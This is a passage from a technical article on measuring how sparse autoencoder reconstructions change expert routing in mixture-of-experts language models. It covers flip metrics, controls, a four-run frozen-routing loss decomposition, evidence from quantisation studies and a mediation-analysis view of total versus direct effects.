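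The *overlap* of the selected sets, $\lvert S \cap S'\rvert / k$, distinguishes those two cases. Some papers use the Jaccard similarity instead, which divides the number of shared experts by the number that appear in either set. The two measures are easy to confuse but give different values. If one of the eight selected experts is replaced, the overlap is 7/8, or 0.875, but the Jaccard similarity is 7/9, or 0.778. Neither measure accounts for how much weight the replaced expert carried.

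Another count is how often the expert with the largest gate weight changes. It misses every swap below the top expert, and it includes cases where the first and second experts trade places, which is not a routing flip.

*Gate weight moved* is half the sum of the absolute changes in gate weight over all experts, counting an unselected expert's weight as zero:

$$M_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \bigl\lvert g_i - g'_i \bigr\rvert.$$

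If the gate weights sum to one, this measure of change runs from 0, when the weights stay the same, to 1, when every selected expert is replaced. It also includes shifts in weight among experts that stay selected. Adding up the original gate weights of the experts that dropped out isolates the flips. Neither number measures how similar the new expert's computation is to the old one's.

Table 5 shows the counts for three invented cases with k = 4. In the unmodified run, experts A to D have gate weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10.

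| Spliced run | Any change | Overlap | Top expert changed | Gate weight moved | Weight of dropped experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E replaces D at the same weight | yes | 0.75 | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E replaces A; new weights B 0.40, C 0.25, D 0.20, E 0.15 | yes | 0.75 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same experts; A falls to 0.36 and B rises to 0.39 | no | 1.00 | yes | 0.14 | 0 |

*Table 5. Invented numbers. Five ways of counting a change in routing at one token and layer.*

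The first two cases have the same flip rate and overlap, but the second removes the expert that supplied half the weight. The third has no flip but moves more gate weight than the first.

A final useful measurement is the first layer at which each token's set of selected experts changes. It partly separates flips caused by the autoencoder's error from flips that result from earlier flips. The separation is incomplete because attention can bring in disturbances from other tokens. Splicing in the reconstruction at only one token per text removes most of this ambiguity but requires many more runs.

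Evaluators need to state the denominator for any flip count they report. If 12 of a model's 48 routers are downstream of a splice and 10% of their decisions change, the flip rate is 10% over the routers it can affect but 2.5% over the whole model. The share of tokens with at least one flip will be higher than either rate.

The effect of a flip can also depend on its layer, which an average over layers hides. In *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) added noise to the routing of different groups of layers during text generation. Disturbing late layers changed the accuracy and diversity of the answers more than disturbing a corresponding group of early layers, even though an early flip has more layers in which to spread. The last eight layers had the widest effect. These results are a good reason to publish the flip rate by layer.

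### Controls

**The noise floor.** Two runs of the same model on the same text may not agree exactly. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons. The sum of floating-point numbers depends on the order of addition, and software may choose a low-level routine that uses a different order depending on the hardware, data type or batch size. When two experts' router scores are nearly tied, the resulting difference can be enough to swap one expert for the other.

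Repeating the clean run gives a first estimate of this noise. But a repeat with exactly the same settings may match the original bit for bit and show no flips, while the spliced run goes through different code and has noise of its own. A better test is an *identity splice*, which runs the same replacement code but puts the original activation back. Its flip rate is the noise floor for the experiment. A flip rate of 12% against a floor of 0.1% needs no correction. If the two rates are close, the count can't support any conclusion about the autoencoder.

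**Random error of the same length.** This control shows whether the autoencoder's error is unusually harmful for its size. At each token, draw a random direction $u_t$ from a Gaussian distribution and replace the activation with

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \lVert e_t\rVert\,\frac{u_t}{\lVert u_t\rVert}.$$

The length has to match token by token, because matching only the average would give some tokens far too much error and others far too little. Measuring how much the result varies requires several random draws.

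Earlier work on dense models compared autoencoder errors with random errors. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites a finding by Gurnee from the same year that autoencoder errors are "pathological", meaning that reconstructions raise the cross-entropy loss more than random errors do. Gurnee tested residual-stream autoencoders on GPT-2 small and compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the next-token distribution about 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. For autoencoders on the attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The gap on the residual stream persisted when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, so similar errors accumulating across the text don't fully explain it.

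In GPT-2 small, flips cannot explain why autoencoder error raises the loss more than random error of equal length, because the model has no routers. Attributing the same gap to routing in a mixture-of-experts model therefore requires showing that the flip rates differ too. If the autoencoder causes more flips than the random error, its errors are probably concentrated in directions that affect the routers. If it causes fewer flips but a larger loss increase, the extra loss probably has another cause, perhaps changes in the inputs to the experts and attention heads.

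Later work gives a reason why autoencoder error differs from random error. *Decomposing the Dark Matter* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the error's norm. It also reports that larger autoencoders mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. If this holds in mixture-of-experts models, two autoencoders for the same layer may well cause flips at many of the same tokens, so it makes sense to compare them token by token rather than by their averages. The same result suggests another control, in which each token receives another token's error vector, rescaled to the length of its own. This keeps the typical directions of the autoencoder's errors but breaks their connection with the activation.

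**The parts of the error inside and outside the router row space.** Ye and colleagues split activations into these two parts, and the same projection works on an error. With $P$ as the projection onto the row space,

$$e_{\text{in}} = Pe, \qquad e_{\text{out}} = e - Pe,$$

and the evaluator runs the model once on $x - e_{\text{in}}$ and once on $x - e_{\text{out}}$. One should first subtract the average router row, as Labzin and colleagues do. (DeepSeek-V3's router is an exception. It applies a sigmoid before adding the balancing bias, so an equal rise in the inputs to the sigmoid can change the ranking.)

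If the splice replaces exactly the vector that the router's matrix multiplies, the run with $e_{\text{in}}$ alone must produce the same selected sets at that router as the full reconstruction, and the run with $e_{\text{out}}$ alone must produce no flips there. Both results follow from linear algebra, so at this router the control only checks that the code is correct. The control is informative only at later routers. If $e_{\text{out}}$ causes nearly as many flips in later layers as the full error, then preventing flips at the first router would not have protected the later routing. If the splice is on the residual stream before normalisation or attention, the split is not exact even at the first router, and $e_{\text{out}}$ may cause some flips there.

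The inside part is usually the shorter of the two, so comparing their damage directly is unfair. A fairerYardstick is a random vector inside the row space with the same length as $e_{\text{in}}$. If $e_{\text{in}}$ causes more flips than that vector, the autoencoder's error tends to point towards nearby boundaries.

### Flip rates in related settings

No published study appears to have counted the routing flips caused by splicing a sparse autoencoder into a mixture-of-experts language model. Recent work on such models often does not run the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction. For example, in *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) built an autoencoder for Gemma-4-26B-A4B that gives each expert its own small dictionary and uses only the dictionaries of the selected experts. At block 15, it explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs, compared with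 38.7% for a version with randomised expert identities. Bistras and Johnson state that they have not tested downstream loss or causal faithfulness.

The closest measurements of flips come from reinforcement learning, where a language model generates answers and then trains on them. Developers commonly generate the text with one program, the inference engine, and compute the probabilities for the update with another, the training engine. The two engines use the same weights but round numbers differently. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine SGLang, then passed the same tokens through the training engine Megatron and compared the experts selected at each layer.

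| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Routing decisions with different experts | about 10% |
| Tokens with a difference in at least one layer | 94% |
| Average number of routers that differ per token | about 6 of 48 |
| KL divergence between the engines, free routing | 0.00154 |
| KL divergence with the inference engine's selected sets replayed | 0.00075 |
| KL divergence for Qwen3-8B, a dense model | 0.00064 |

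*Table 6. Published measurements from a related setting: two engines running the same model, with no autoencoder. From Ma and colleagues.*

The first two rows describe the same runs, so the difference between them shows how much the choice of count matters. They can also be used to test whether flips in different layers are independent. If they were, a flip rate of 10% per layer would leave only $0.9^{48}$, or 0.6%, of tokens without any flip. The actual share was 6%, ten times as many. Flips therefore cluster on some tokens, but in this model not nearly enough to keep most tokens free of flips.

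Replaying the selected sets of experts halved the disagreement between the two engines, bringing it close to that of the dense model Qwen3-8B. The training engine still computed the gate weights from its own logits during replay, so the improvement came from fixing which experts ran. Replay also cut the number of tokens to which the engines gave very different probabilities by about a factor of ten. The comparison with Qwen3-8B is only a rough guide to how much disagreement would remain without routing, because the two models also differ in size and design. Replay can also split a splice's loss increase into the part caused by routing changes and the rest.

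An evaluator who runs the clean model in one engine and the spliced model in another could find flips in a tenth of all routing decisions even if the autoencoder caused none of them. Both runs therefore need the same engine, numerical precision and batch layout.

A splice might change fewer router decisions than the 10% that rounding differences change, because rounding differences arise in every operation from the first layer on, while a splice introduces error at only one location. Flip rates may also differ between models and kinds of text. But an autoencoder's error is much larger than a single rounding error. Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changes a number by at most about 0.4%. Lasy and colleagues' autoencoder for layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b leaves 13.7% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about 37% as long as the activation's typical distance from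 the mean. A splice early in Qwen3-30B-A3B would therefore probably change more than 10% of later decisions, but nobody has measured this.

The small KL divergence shows that many flips can do little damage. Expert selection changed in an average of six routers per token, but the divergence was only about 0.0015, and replay removed about 0.0008 of that. Most of these flips presumably happened at near ties. An autoencoder's larger error can also replace experts that scored well above the cutoff, so its flips might do more damage on average.

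He and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the router logits of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. As they increased the noise's standard deviation, the share of changed expert assignments and the share of changed top experts rose, while the Jaccard similarity of the selected sets fell. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the rates in the text, so there are no exact figures to compare with other work. With more noise, the token that the model had originally ranked first also fell further down its list of predictions, and the 20 most likely tokens overlapped less with the original 20.

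Adding noise to the logits is a useful extra control because it differs from a splice in two ways. The noise is independent for each expert, whereas an autoencoder's error changes the logits of experts with similar router rows together. The noise also leaves the activation unchanged, so the experts still receive correct inputs, at least until the first flip. The noise added to the clean run's logits should match the typical size of the logit changes in the spliced run, after subtracting the average change over all experts. If the splice causes many more flips than the noise, the autoencoder's errors favour particular swaps.

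Training experiments by He and colleagues suggest that the flip rate alone is a poor guide to harm. They trained models on answers generated with either uniform or adaptive routing noise. Uniform noise had the same strength everywhere, while adaptive noise was stronger where the router strongly preferred a few experts and weaker where it was undecided. Both produced the same flip rate, but average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 38.7% with uniform noise and 42.1% with adaptive noise, compared with 39.7% without noise.

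In the same study, when the four highest-ranked experts were fixed and only the other four could change, accuracy stayed above the noise-free baseline over a wide range of noise levels. Without this restriction, it fell to nearly 32% at a noise scale of 0.8. The models learned from the noisy answers but were tested with normal routing, so these accuracies do not measure the immediate damage of a flip. They still support reporting the gate weight of dropped experts next to the flip rate.

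### Predicting routes from autoencoder features

*RouterInterp*, presented at ICML 2026, comes closest to connecting autoencoders with routing. Lasy and colleagues tested how well the features active at a token predict which experts will run. For each expert, they trained a logistic regression on the sparse code to predict whether that expert was selected. They scored the predictions with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each expert and averages over experts. A perfect predictor scores 1. If every expert ran for an eighth of the tokens, always predicting "selected" would score about 0.22.

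At layer 11 of OLMoE-1B-7B, the autoencoder features scored 0.740, compared with 0.680 for an equally sparse set of principal components and 0.564 for predictions from the current token's identity alone. The features had a larger advantage at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, where they scored 0.730, compared with 0.586 for the best other sparse representation and 0.296 for the current token. Table 7 gives the results for all five layers tested in gpt-oss-20b, using the autoencoders with 128 active features.

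| Layer | Variance unexplained | F1 from autoencoder features | F1 from best other sparse representation | Rank correlation with router probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.544 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.077 | 0.702 | 0.638 | 0.809 |
| 12 | 0.137 | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.741 |
| 16 | 0.191 | 0.439 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| 20 | 0.117 | 0.789 | 0.630 | 0.817 |

*Table 7. Published measurements from a related setting: predicting the selected experts of gpt-oss-20b from sparse representations, with no splice. From Lasy and colleagues.*

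Lasy and colleagues connect weak prediction with poor reconstruction. Layer 16 fits this pattern, with the worst reconstruction and the lowest F1 score, but layer 4 has the second-lowest score despite having the best reconstruction of the five layers. Across all five, the correlation between unexplained variance and F1 is only about −0.3. In this small sample, explained variance is therefore a weak indicator of how much routing information the features carry.

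The routing information is also spread over many features. At layer 12, keeping only the strongest feature at each token gave an F1 of 0.185, keeping 32 gave 0.632 and keeping all 128 gave 0.730. Weakly active features therefore help predict the routes, so a sparser autoencoder might lose some of that information even if its reconstruction error rose only slightly.

None of this shows that the model would select the same experts if it ran on the reconstruction. The logistic regression learns its own weights from examples of correct routing, whereas in a spliced run the model's existing router receives the decoder's output. A code can contain all the information needed to identify the experts even if the decoded vector is on the wrong side of a routing boundary. The scores are also too coarse. If a predictor always named exactly four experts, an F1 of 0.73 would mean that about 2.9 were right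 on average, and most tokens would have at least one wrong.

The reverse inference also fails, because a reconstruction could preserve the selected set of experts well despite a mediocre prediction score. The features come from before the attention step and the router comes after it, so routing depends partly on other tokens that the regression never receives. The headline result of *RouterInterp*, an improvement of about 65% over token statistics (57% in the ICML abstract), is even further from a flip count. It measures how well a language model can identify an expert's tokens from a written description of the expert.

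One part of the method could help to estimate flips, however. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues compute $m_i$, the gap between its router logit and the $k$-th highest logit among all the other experts. It is positive for a selected expert and negative for the rest. (For the lowest-ranked selected expert, it equals the routing margin.) They use the gradient of $m_i$ to estimate how much each feature supports the selection of expert $i$, and note that the resulting score ignores the reconstruction error. The same gradient gives an estimate for the error itself:

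$$m_i(\hat{x}) \approx m_i(x) - e\cdot\nabla m_i(x).$$

If the estimate is negative for a selected expert, that expert will probably lose its place in the selected set. The gap varies smoothly with the activation as long as the same competitor sets the threshold, so a first-order estimate can work for the gap even though it fails for the jump in the layer's output. The estimate covers only the first router after the splice and becomes unreliable when the error is large, but it can identify the tokens most at risk of a flip without running the spliced model.

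## Splitting the loss increase by freezing the routes

A flip count does not measure how much the flips raise the loss. To estimate that, an evaluator can splice in the reconstruction while making every later router use the experts it selected in the unmodified run. If the loss increase shrinks, the reduction is one measure of the flips' contribution. Another, equally defensible measure can be half as large, so the full design takes four runs.

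### The four runs

All four runs read the same tokens in the same engine, with the same numerical precision and batch layout.

1. In the *clean run*, the model keeps its original activations and the routers choose freely.
2. In the *free run*, the reconstruction replaces the activation and the routers choose freely. This gives the usual spliced-in loss.
3. In the *frozen run*, the reconstruction replaces the activation, but every router after the splice uses its selected sets from the clean run.
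4. In the *reverse run*, the model keeps its original activations, but every router after the splice location uses its selected sets from the free run.

| | Selected sets of the clean run | Selected sets of the free run |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 2.50 (clean run) | 2.56 (reverse run) |
| Reconstruction | 2.58 (frozen run) | 2.70 (free run) |

*Table 8. Invented numbers. Losses in the four runs.*

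The total loss increase is 2.70 − 2.50 = 0.20. Restoring the clean routes in the free run lowers the loss from 2.70 to 2.58, so by this subtraction routing accounts for 0.12 of the increase and everything else for 0.08. Imposing the changed routes on the clean run raises the loss from 2.50 to 2.56, so by this comparison routing accounts for 0.06 and everything else for 0.14. Averaging the two estimates gives 0.09 for routing and 0.11 for the rest.

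The two answers differ because flips do more damage in this example when the activation is already wrong. The size of this *interaction* is

$$I = L_{\text{free}} - L_{\text{frozen}} - L_{\text{reverse}} + L_{\text{clean}} = 2.70 - 2.58 - 2.56 + 2.50 = 0.06.$$

The increase of 0.20 therefore consists of 0.06 from the flips alone, 0.08 from the reconstruction error alone and 0.06 that appears only when both are present. The order of subtraction determines whether this interaction counts toward routing or the reconstruction error, so routing's share is either 0.12 or 0.06. Averaging the two orders splits the interaction equally and gives routing 0.09. For two causes, this average is the Shapley value, which game theory defines as each cause's contribution averaged over every order of adding the causes. The average is convenient, but reporting only 0.09 hides the interaction, because the average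 would be the same if both orders gave 0.09.

An interaction can appear even if the new experts don't handle the disturbed activation especially badly. Suppose the loss rises by the square of the shift in the model's outputs, and the flips and the remaining error each shift the outputs by one unit in the same direction. Each alone raises the loss by one unit, but together they raise it by four, so the interaction is two units. If the two shifts were at right angles, the joint increase would be two units and the interaction would be zero.

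The interaction can also be negative. If the reverse run's loss were 2.66 and the other three losses stayed the same, the flips would raise the loss by 0.16 on the original activation but only 0.12 on the reconstruction. The new experts would then suit the reconstruction, which led the routers to choose them, better than the original activation. In an extreme case, the frozen loss exceeds the free loss, which means that letting the routers respond to the error reduced the damage.

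Freezing only some of the later routers can help locate the damage. One might freeze the first ten routers after the splice and, separately, the next ten. The two effects may not add up to the effect of freezing all twenty, for the same reason that the two orders give different results.

### Replaying the experts or their gate weights too

Frozen routing fixes which experts run, but the gate weights can still change. With a softmax over the selected experts, a replayed expert $i$ in the recorded set $S$ receives

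$$g_i^{\text{replay}} = \frac{e^{s'_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s'_j}},$$

where $s'$ denotes the scores in the current run. Ma and colleagues replayed routes between two engines in this way. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the same formula and points out that hidden states, logits and later layers can still differ from the original run.

Replaying only the selected sets isolates the effect of changing them. The remaining loss increase still includes the effects of smooth changes in the gate weights and of errors in the inputs to attention and the experts. Replaying the gate weights as well isolates the router's entire influence, so any remaining increase must come through other parts of the model. Running both versions separates the effect of the selected sets from that of the gate weights. If also replaying the weights lowered the frozen loss from 2.58 to 2.55,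 the altered weights would account for 0.03 of the increase, given the clean selected sets.

Replaying only the sets is better for measuring flips, because a gate weight that shifts slightly in response to a small error behaves like the smooth computations in a dense model. Evaluators should still say which version they used, because results from the two are not comparable.

The choice matters most in the reverse run. In the earlier invented example with four experts, two experts run, and A, B and D have clean logits of 2.00, 1.00 and −1.00. If a large error raises D's logit to 1.50 and leaves the others unchanged, D replaces B in the free run and receives a gate weight of 0.378. The reverse run also uses D, but the model recomputes the weights from the clean logits, so D receives only 0.047, about an eighth as much. With D contributing so little, the reverse run understates how much the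 flip raised the loss. Near ties avoid this problem if the balancing biases do not separate the two experts' gate weights, because the experts have similar logits in both runs.

### Why loss recovered can hide or reverse the result

Loss recovered compares the loss increase from using the autoencoder's reconstruction with the increase from setting the activation to zero. Zeroing also changes the inputs to later routers, so freezing the routes can lower the loss in the zeroed run as well. The numerator and the denominator then both change.

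| Routing | Spliced-in loss | Loss with the activation zeroed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 2.70 | 10.5 | 0.975 |
| Frozen, mild effect on the zeroed run | 2.58 | 8.5 | 0.987 |
| Frozen, strong effect on the zeroed run | 2.58 | 4.5 | 0.960 |

*Table 9. Invented numbers. Loss recovered with free and frozen routing, for a clean loss of 2.50.*

With free routing, the score is 1 − 0.20/8.0 = 0.975. Freezing the routes reduces the loss increase from 0.20 to 0.08. If the zeroed loss falls to 8.5, the score rises to 1 − 0.08/6.0 = 0.987. If it falls to 4.5, the score drops to 1 − 0.08/2.0 = 0.960, even though the reconstruction is the same and the model predicts text better than with free routing. At a zeroed loss of 5.70, the scores with free and frozen routing would be equal, so the metric would not show the effect of routing at all.

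The reversal cannot happen in some setups. If a model has no bias terms and the evaluator zeroes the whole residual stream at every token, the stream stays at zero because normalisation, attention and the experts all return zero. Which experts the router selects then makes no difference. The final prediction is uniform over the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens the loss is about 11.9 under either kind of routing. The routes matter if the model has biases, if the evaluator leaves some tokens intact, or if the splice covers only one component's output.

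Two autoencoders at the same location in the same model share both zeroed losses, so this problem doesn't affect their ranking under either free or frozen routing. The problem arises when a free score is compared with a frozen one. Anyone who needs loss recovered for both conditions can use the zeroed loss from free routing as a common reference. The scores here would then be 0.975 for free routing and 1 − 0.08/8.0 = 0.990 for frozen routing, which ranks the two conditions the same way as their loss increases do.

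The evaluator should report the four losses, the two estimates of routing's contribution (0.12 and 0.06 here) and the interaction. The average can follow these figures but should not replace them. A report that includes loss recovered should also give the zeroed loss under each kind of routing. Because the split depends on small differences, the evaluator should calculate it separately for each text and give a standard error over texts, not over tokens. The section "Deciding whether a flip counts against the autoencoder" discusses whether a benchmark should rank autoencoders by the free or the frozen loss.

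### When replay gives a misleading answer

Frozen routing gives the spliced run information from the clean run. Suppose an autoencoder loses the feature that marks a passage as French. The replayed routes may still send the passage's tokens to experts that handle French well, which would restore part of the lost information. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* found that a model's routes contain a great deal of information about its input. Some of the 0.12 in the example could therefore come from restoring information that the autoencoder discarded, not from undoing arbitrary flips.

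To detect whether clean routes supply useful information that the activation lacks, one can replace the activation with its average over all tokens, which contains nothing specific to any token, and compare free with frozen routing. If freezing the clean routes still lowers the loss substantially, they are supplying such information. In the strong example in Table 9, the routes alone reduce the loss with a zeroed activation from 10.5 to 4.5, which would be another warning. The test does not show how much information the routes add to a good reconstruction, which already contains most of it.

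Frozen routing can also give experts inputs that their router would normally send elsewhere. A test by Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, shows how much unsuitable routes can harm performance. Their language model passes each token through the same 12 layers eight times, and each layer runs two of its 25 experts. They let the routers choose normally on the first pass and reused those choices on passes two to eight, with the gate weights recomputed each time.

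Freezing the routes lowered accuracy on all six multiple-choice benchmarks, by 11.2 points on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), 9.6 on ARC-Easy, 8.7 on BoolQ and 8.3 on ARC-Challenge, but only 1.5 on PIQA and 1.0 on COPA. With normal routing, the top expert differed between adjacent passes in 49.4% of cases, so freezing overrode many changes that the model had learned to make. An autoencoder test replays routes from the same token at the same layer, which should suit the reconstruction much better than routes from another pass, but freezing them could still do some harm.

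In a splice, unsuitable inputs show up as tokens whose loss is higher with frozen routing than with free routing. It also helps to record each replayed expert's rank in the current run. When k = 8, a replayed expert ranked ninth is a mild mismatch, while one ranked ninetieth is serious. In a model that does not renormalise its gate weights, replaying low-ranked experts also shrinks the layer's output by reducing the total gate weight, so a fall in that total reveals the problem.

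The remaining problems come from software. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful control, which is to replay a model's own routes through the intervention code and require the loss to match the original exactly. For a splice, replaying the clean run's routes in the clean run should give a loss of 2.50, and replaying the free run's routes in the free run should give 2.70.

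However, an intervention that has no effect would pass both checks. The evaluator should therefore also replay deliberately wrong routes, confirm that the loss changes, and record which experts ran.

Fused kernels, which combine several operations in one routine, may select experts internally, where code attached to the router's output cannot change the selection. In that case, the frozen loss equals the free loss to the last digit. Switching to unfused code only for the replay runs would add routing flips from rounding differences, so all four runs should use the same code.

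Sakthivel and colleagues found a related failure with Transformers, a Python library for running language models. From version 5, the library packs the experts' weights into combined arrays. A quantisation tool that looked for separate layers found none for the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it compressed only the attention weights and raised no error. Replay code that looks for individual expert modules could fail in the same way.

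A balancing bias makes replay inexact if the code computes the gate weights from the biased logits instead of the unbiased scores. Suppose expert A has a score of 2.00 and no bias, while C has a score of 0.46 and a bias of 0.50. The router selects both, and the correct gate weight for C is 0.177. Computing the softmax from the biased logits, 2.00 and 0.96, gives C a weight of 0.261, which is nearly 50% too high. The selected sets still match, so the self-replay test can detect the mistake only through the loss or a comparison of gate weights.

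Missing or misaligned records also cause problems. *T1* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning for agents that use a computer terminal, warns that replay depends on the quality of the recorded routes. In *Task-Phase-Conditioned Expert Routing Is Not a Reliable Proxy for Quantization Sensitivity* (2026), a bug dropped some of the recorded routing data without an error message. Counting the recorded experts catches this, because the record should contain exactly k different experts for every token at every mixture-of-experts layer. The count misses a complete record that is shifted by one token, but the self-replay test catches it.

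### Evidence from quantised models

No published study appears to have split an autoencoder's loss increase into these parts. The closest evidence comes from quantisation, which stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits. Quantisation and splicing both change expert selection through errors in the router's input, but only quantisation introduces errors in every layer and changes the experts themselves.

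In *EAC-MoE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) did a four-run test with 3-bit quantisation. They recorded the selection scores of each full-precision model and its quantised version on WikiText-2, then made each model use the other's scores. Swapping the scores replays the gate weights as well as the selected sets of experts.

| Run | Mixtral-8x7B | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model, own routes | 3.84 | 6.51 |
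| Full-precision model, quantised model's routes | 4.17 | 6.76 |
| Quantised model, full-precision routes | 4.21 | 6.81 |
| Quantised model, own routes | 4.65 | 7.17 |
| Routing's share, added to the full-precision model | 43% | 39% |
| Routing's share, removed from the quantised model | 52% | 53% |

*Table 10. Published perplexities from a related setting: 3-bit quantisation, with no autoencoder. From Chen and colleagues. The shares in the last two rows are calculated from the perplexities after converting them to losses.*

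Routing accounts for roughly half of the loss increase in both models, whichever order is used. The interaction is 9% of the total for Mixtral and 14% for DeepSeek, well below the 30% in the invented example. Converting perplexities to losses matters because the size of an interaction depends on the scale. For Mixtral, subtracting the perplexities directly would give an interaction of 14% instead of 9%.

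These shares were measured on a severely damaged model. In the same paper's main experiments, Mixtral quantised to about three bits per weight had a perplexity of only 4.16, so the four-run test probably used a cruder quantiser. Some of the experts that lost their place also fell well below the cutoff. When Chen and colleagues quantised DeepSeek-MoE-16B to 2 bits, 95.9% of the displaced experts still ranked in the top 16 of 64. This model runs six experts per token, so sixteenth place is ten places below the cutoff.

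Chen and colleagues also adjusted the routers of quantised models to bring their choices closer to those of the original models. For Mixtral at about two bits per weight, this lowered perplexity from 5.51 to 5.09 and raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 62.56% to 66.31%. At about three bits, perplexity fell only from 4.16 to 4.14, but accuracy rose from 68.92% to 72.21%. A change in routing can therefore affect task accuracy even if it hardly changes the average loss.

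*EAQuant* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in OLMoE-7B. It tuned the quantisation of the router's weights so that the router's scores and its probabilities for the leading experts matched the originals more closely. With 3-bit weights and 4-bit activations, this alone raised average accuracy on five tasks from 63.30% to 64.20%. The paper prints the gain as 1.90 points, but its own figures give 0.90. About three quarters of the gain came from one benchmark, BoolQ. Perplexity fell only from 10.77 to 10.71, which removes about 1.5% of the loss increase from quantisation.

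With 4-bit weights and activations, the same adjustment raised accuracy from 66.69% to 67.97% and removed about 3% of the loss increase. Neither figure estimates routing's full share, because the method corrects errors in the router's weights but not in its input. The routes therefore become more similar to the originals but still do not match them.

Sakthivel and colleagues report the strongest evidence against a large routing effect. Compressing the weights of OLMoE-1B-7B to 4 bits changed an average of 0.53 of the eight selected experts per token at each layer. They then made the full-precision model follow the compressed model's selections on about 120,000 token positions, which corresponds to the reverse run. This reproduced only 2.7% of the loss increase from compression. They conclude that the experts are largely interchangeable. In another test, keeping the routers at 16-bit precision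 reduced the changes in expert selection by 20% but raised the loss.

The 2.7% excludes any interaction between the flips and the compression errors. Measuring that interaction would require running the compressed model with the original routes. It would have to be very large, though, to bring the share near the 39% to 53% in *EAC-MoE*. The two studies also differ in the model, the number of bits, the text and whether they replayed gate weights, and no experiment shows which difference matters. An evaluator therefore has no reliable default share for an autoencoder and has to run the split on the model in question.

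### What frozen routes leave behind

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested whether freezing the routes removes the jumps. On 24 multiple-choice questions with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, they replaced two or three selected experts at the last token and measured how the gap between two answer scores changed. They did this once with free routing in the later layers and once with those layers fixed to their originally selected experts, with the gate weights recomputed.

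Predictions of the edits' effects based on first and second derivatives were off by an average of 0.0553 in Qwen under free routing, but by only 0.0002 with the routes frozen. In Gemma, freezing the routes reduced the error from 0.1215 to 0.0014. Using four times as many steps in the calculation barely improved the predictions under free routing. With the selected experts fixed, the model therefore responded smoothly even to a fairly large edit, which supports treating the loss increase under frozen routing as the part without jumps.

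*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path between two inputs. In theory, the total should equal the change in the model's output. Freezing the routes removed most of the discrepancy in one mixture-of-experts model, but some softmax-routed models had a sizeable discrepancy whether or not the routes were frozen.

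A split based on averages can also understate the effect of routing. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, freezing the routes reduced the average size of the edits' effects by only 8.8% in Qwen and 7.2% in Gemma. But the average absolute difference between the free and frozen effects of the *same* edit was 0.0583 in Qwen, or 54% of the average effect, and 0.1233 in Gemma, or 31%. Freezing strengthened some effects and weakened others, and much of the change cancelled out in the average. Xu and colleagues also point out that the fall in prediction error does not measure the share of the effect that routing causes.

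Routing effects on different tokens can cancel in the average loss in the same way. The average absolute difference between each token's free and frozen losses avoids this, and it can be calculated from data the runs already produce.

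## Deciding whether a flip counts against the autoencoder

Free and frozen routing give different losses for the same reconstruction, so a benchmark that ranks autoencoders by a single number has to use one or the other. The right choice depends on the benchmark's purpose, because the two losses measure different effects of the reconstruction error.

### Total and direct effects

Statisticians face the same choice in mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The *total effect* compares treated with untreated patients and includes any effect of the change in their aspirin use. The *natural direct effect* makes the same comparison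 but holds each patient's aspirin use at what it would have been without the drug. The total effect is the right measure of how much the drug helps people as they actually use it, but a manufacturer who plans to remove the side effect needs the natural direct effect.

In a splice, the reconstruction plays the part of the drug, the selected sets that of the aspirin, and the loss that of the disease. The losses from the four runs in the previous section then give

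$$\text{total effect} = L_{\text{free}} - L_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{natural direct effect} = L_{\text{frozen}} - L_{\text{clean}}.$$

With the invented losses used there, the total effect is 0.20 and the direct effect is 0.08. But *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) describes two natural direct effects, one for each condition that can supply the intermediate variable. With the free run's selected sets, the direct effect is the 0.14 from the previous section. Anyone who reports "the direct effect" of a reconstruction error therefore has to state which selected sets the runs used.

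Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, even though it would work if the patient took aspirin anyway. Similarly, a reconstruction error can look harmless under frozen routing because the original experts are insensitive to it, but still do damage in the experts that free routing would select.

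An evaluator can measure both effects directly, because a language model can run on the same token as often as needed. This kind of direct effect is hard to measure in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

The free loss is the right measure for someone who plans to run the model on the reconstruction, for example while steering it. The frozen loss suits someone who wants to know how well the features preserve the rest of the computation, or wants a rough comparison with autoencoders for dense models.

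### Why flips should count

The router is part of the model under study, so a reconstruction that changes the router's logits enough to select other experts has failed to preserve something the model uses. Evaluators already accept this reasoning for attention. In a dense model, an autoencoder's error also changes how much each attention head draws on earlier tokens, and evaluators don't adjust loss recovered for that. Freezing the routes treats the router more leniently than every other component.

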